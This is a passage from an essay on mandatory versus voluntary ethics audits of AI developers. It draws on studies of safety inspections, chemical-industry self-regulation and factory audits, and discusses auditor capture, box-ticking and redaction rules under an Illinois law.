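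No experiment has tested whether compulsory outside review of ethics does better than voluntary review. Studies of safety and pollution are the nearest substitute. David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson studied dangerous workplaces in California, where the state chose some at random for safety inspections. In 2012 they reported that the 409 inspected workplaces had 9.4% fewer injuries afterwards than 409 similar ones that had been eligible but not inspected, and that the injuries cost 26% less. Because the selection was random, this is good evidence that compulsory inspection by officials works.

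The best data on a voluntary scheme come from Responsible Care, which American chemical companies set up in the late 1980s, promising to improve their environmental record. At first nobody outside checked whether they did. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger estimated in 2013 that members' plants emitted 15.9% more pollution, weighted by toxicity, than comparable plants outside the scheme. Members may have relaxed because joining had already given them the reputation they wanted. Compulsory checks can fail too, as in Gujarat, where factory audits were mostly false until the experimenters changed who hired the auditors. So compulsion helps when the reviewer is independent of the company, but may achieve little otherwise.

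### Captured auditors, box-ticking and secrets

Critics of mandatory audits expect auditors to end up serving the companies they audit, as Arthur Andersen did at Enron and private auditors did in Gujarat. The danger is greater in AI, because few people can judge an advanced model and many of them have worked for a developer or hope to. But the Gujarat experiment also showed that such capture can be reduced quickly within the same profession and at the same factories. Illinois has adopted only part of that remedy. It forbids fees that depend on the result, but it could also have the state assign auditors and have a second firm repeat a few audits each year. The critics are right to distrust the present design, but improving it would be better than going back to having no audits.

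Another complaint, similar to Akyol's worry about philosophers at AI companies, is that rules encourage box-ticking. Staff do whatever an auditor can count, such as training sessions. Some of this is unavoidable, and it is worst where the rules list procedures. Questions about results are harder to satisfy with paperwork. Training sessions may change nothing, but a company can't name a deal that compliance staff stopped unless they stopped one. Companies can stage refusals, so an investigator would also need to check how much the deal was worth. Some box-ticking is useful. A clerk can check whether a medical licence is real without thinking deeply about ethics, and that check was needed in 2009, when investigators sent review boards a forged licence.

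Companies also have legitimate reasons for secrecy. Publishing a full account of how a model might help someone make a biological weapon would be dangerous, and patients' records and unreleased products deserve protection too. But a company can show an auditor what it has to keep from the public. The Illinois law lets the auditor read everything relevant on the developer's premises. It also requires the developer to say what kind of material it removed from the published version and why, so that readers can at least tell that, for example, a page on cybersecurity is missing.

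The Illinois arrangement still lets the developer make the final decision on most redactions, and the Act guarantees state officials only a redacted report. An official who could compare the redacted and full versions could tell whether a company was hiding an embarrassing finding or instructions for making a weapon. This kind of check would also suit an ethics board that reviews confidential products. Its members could publish their verdict and mark what they had left out, and someone the company hadn't chosen could read the omitted parts.
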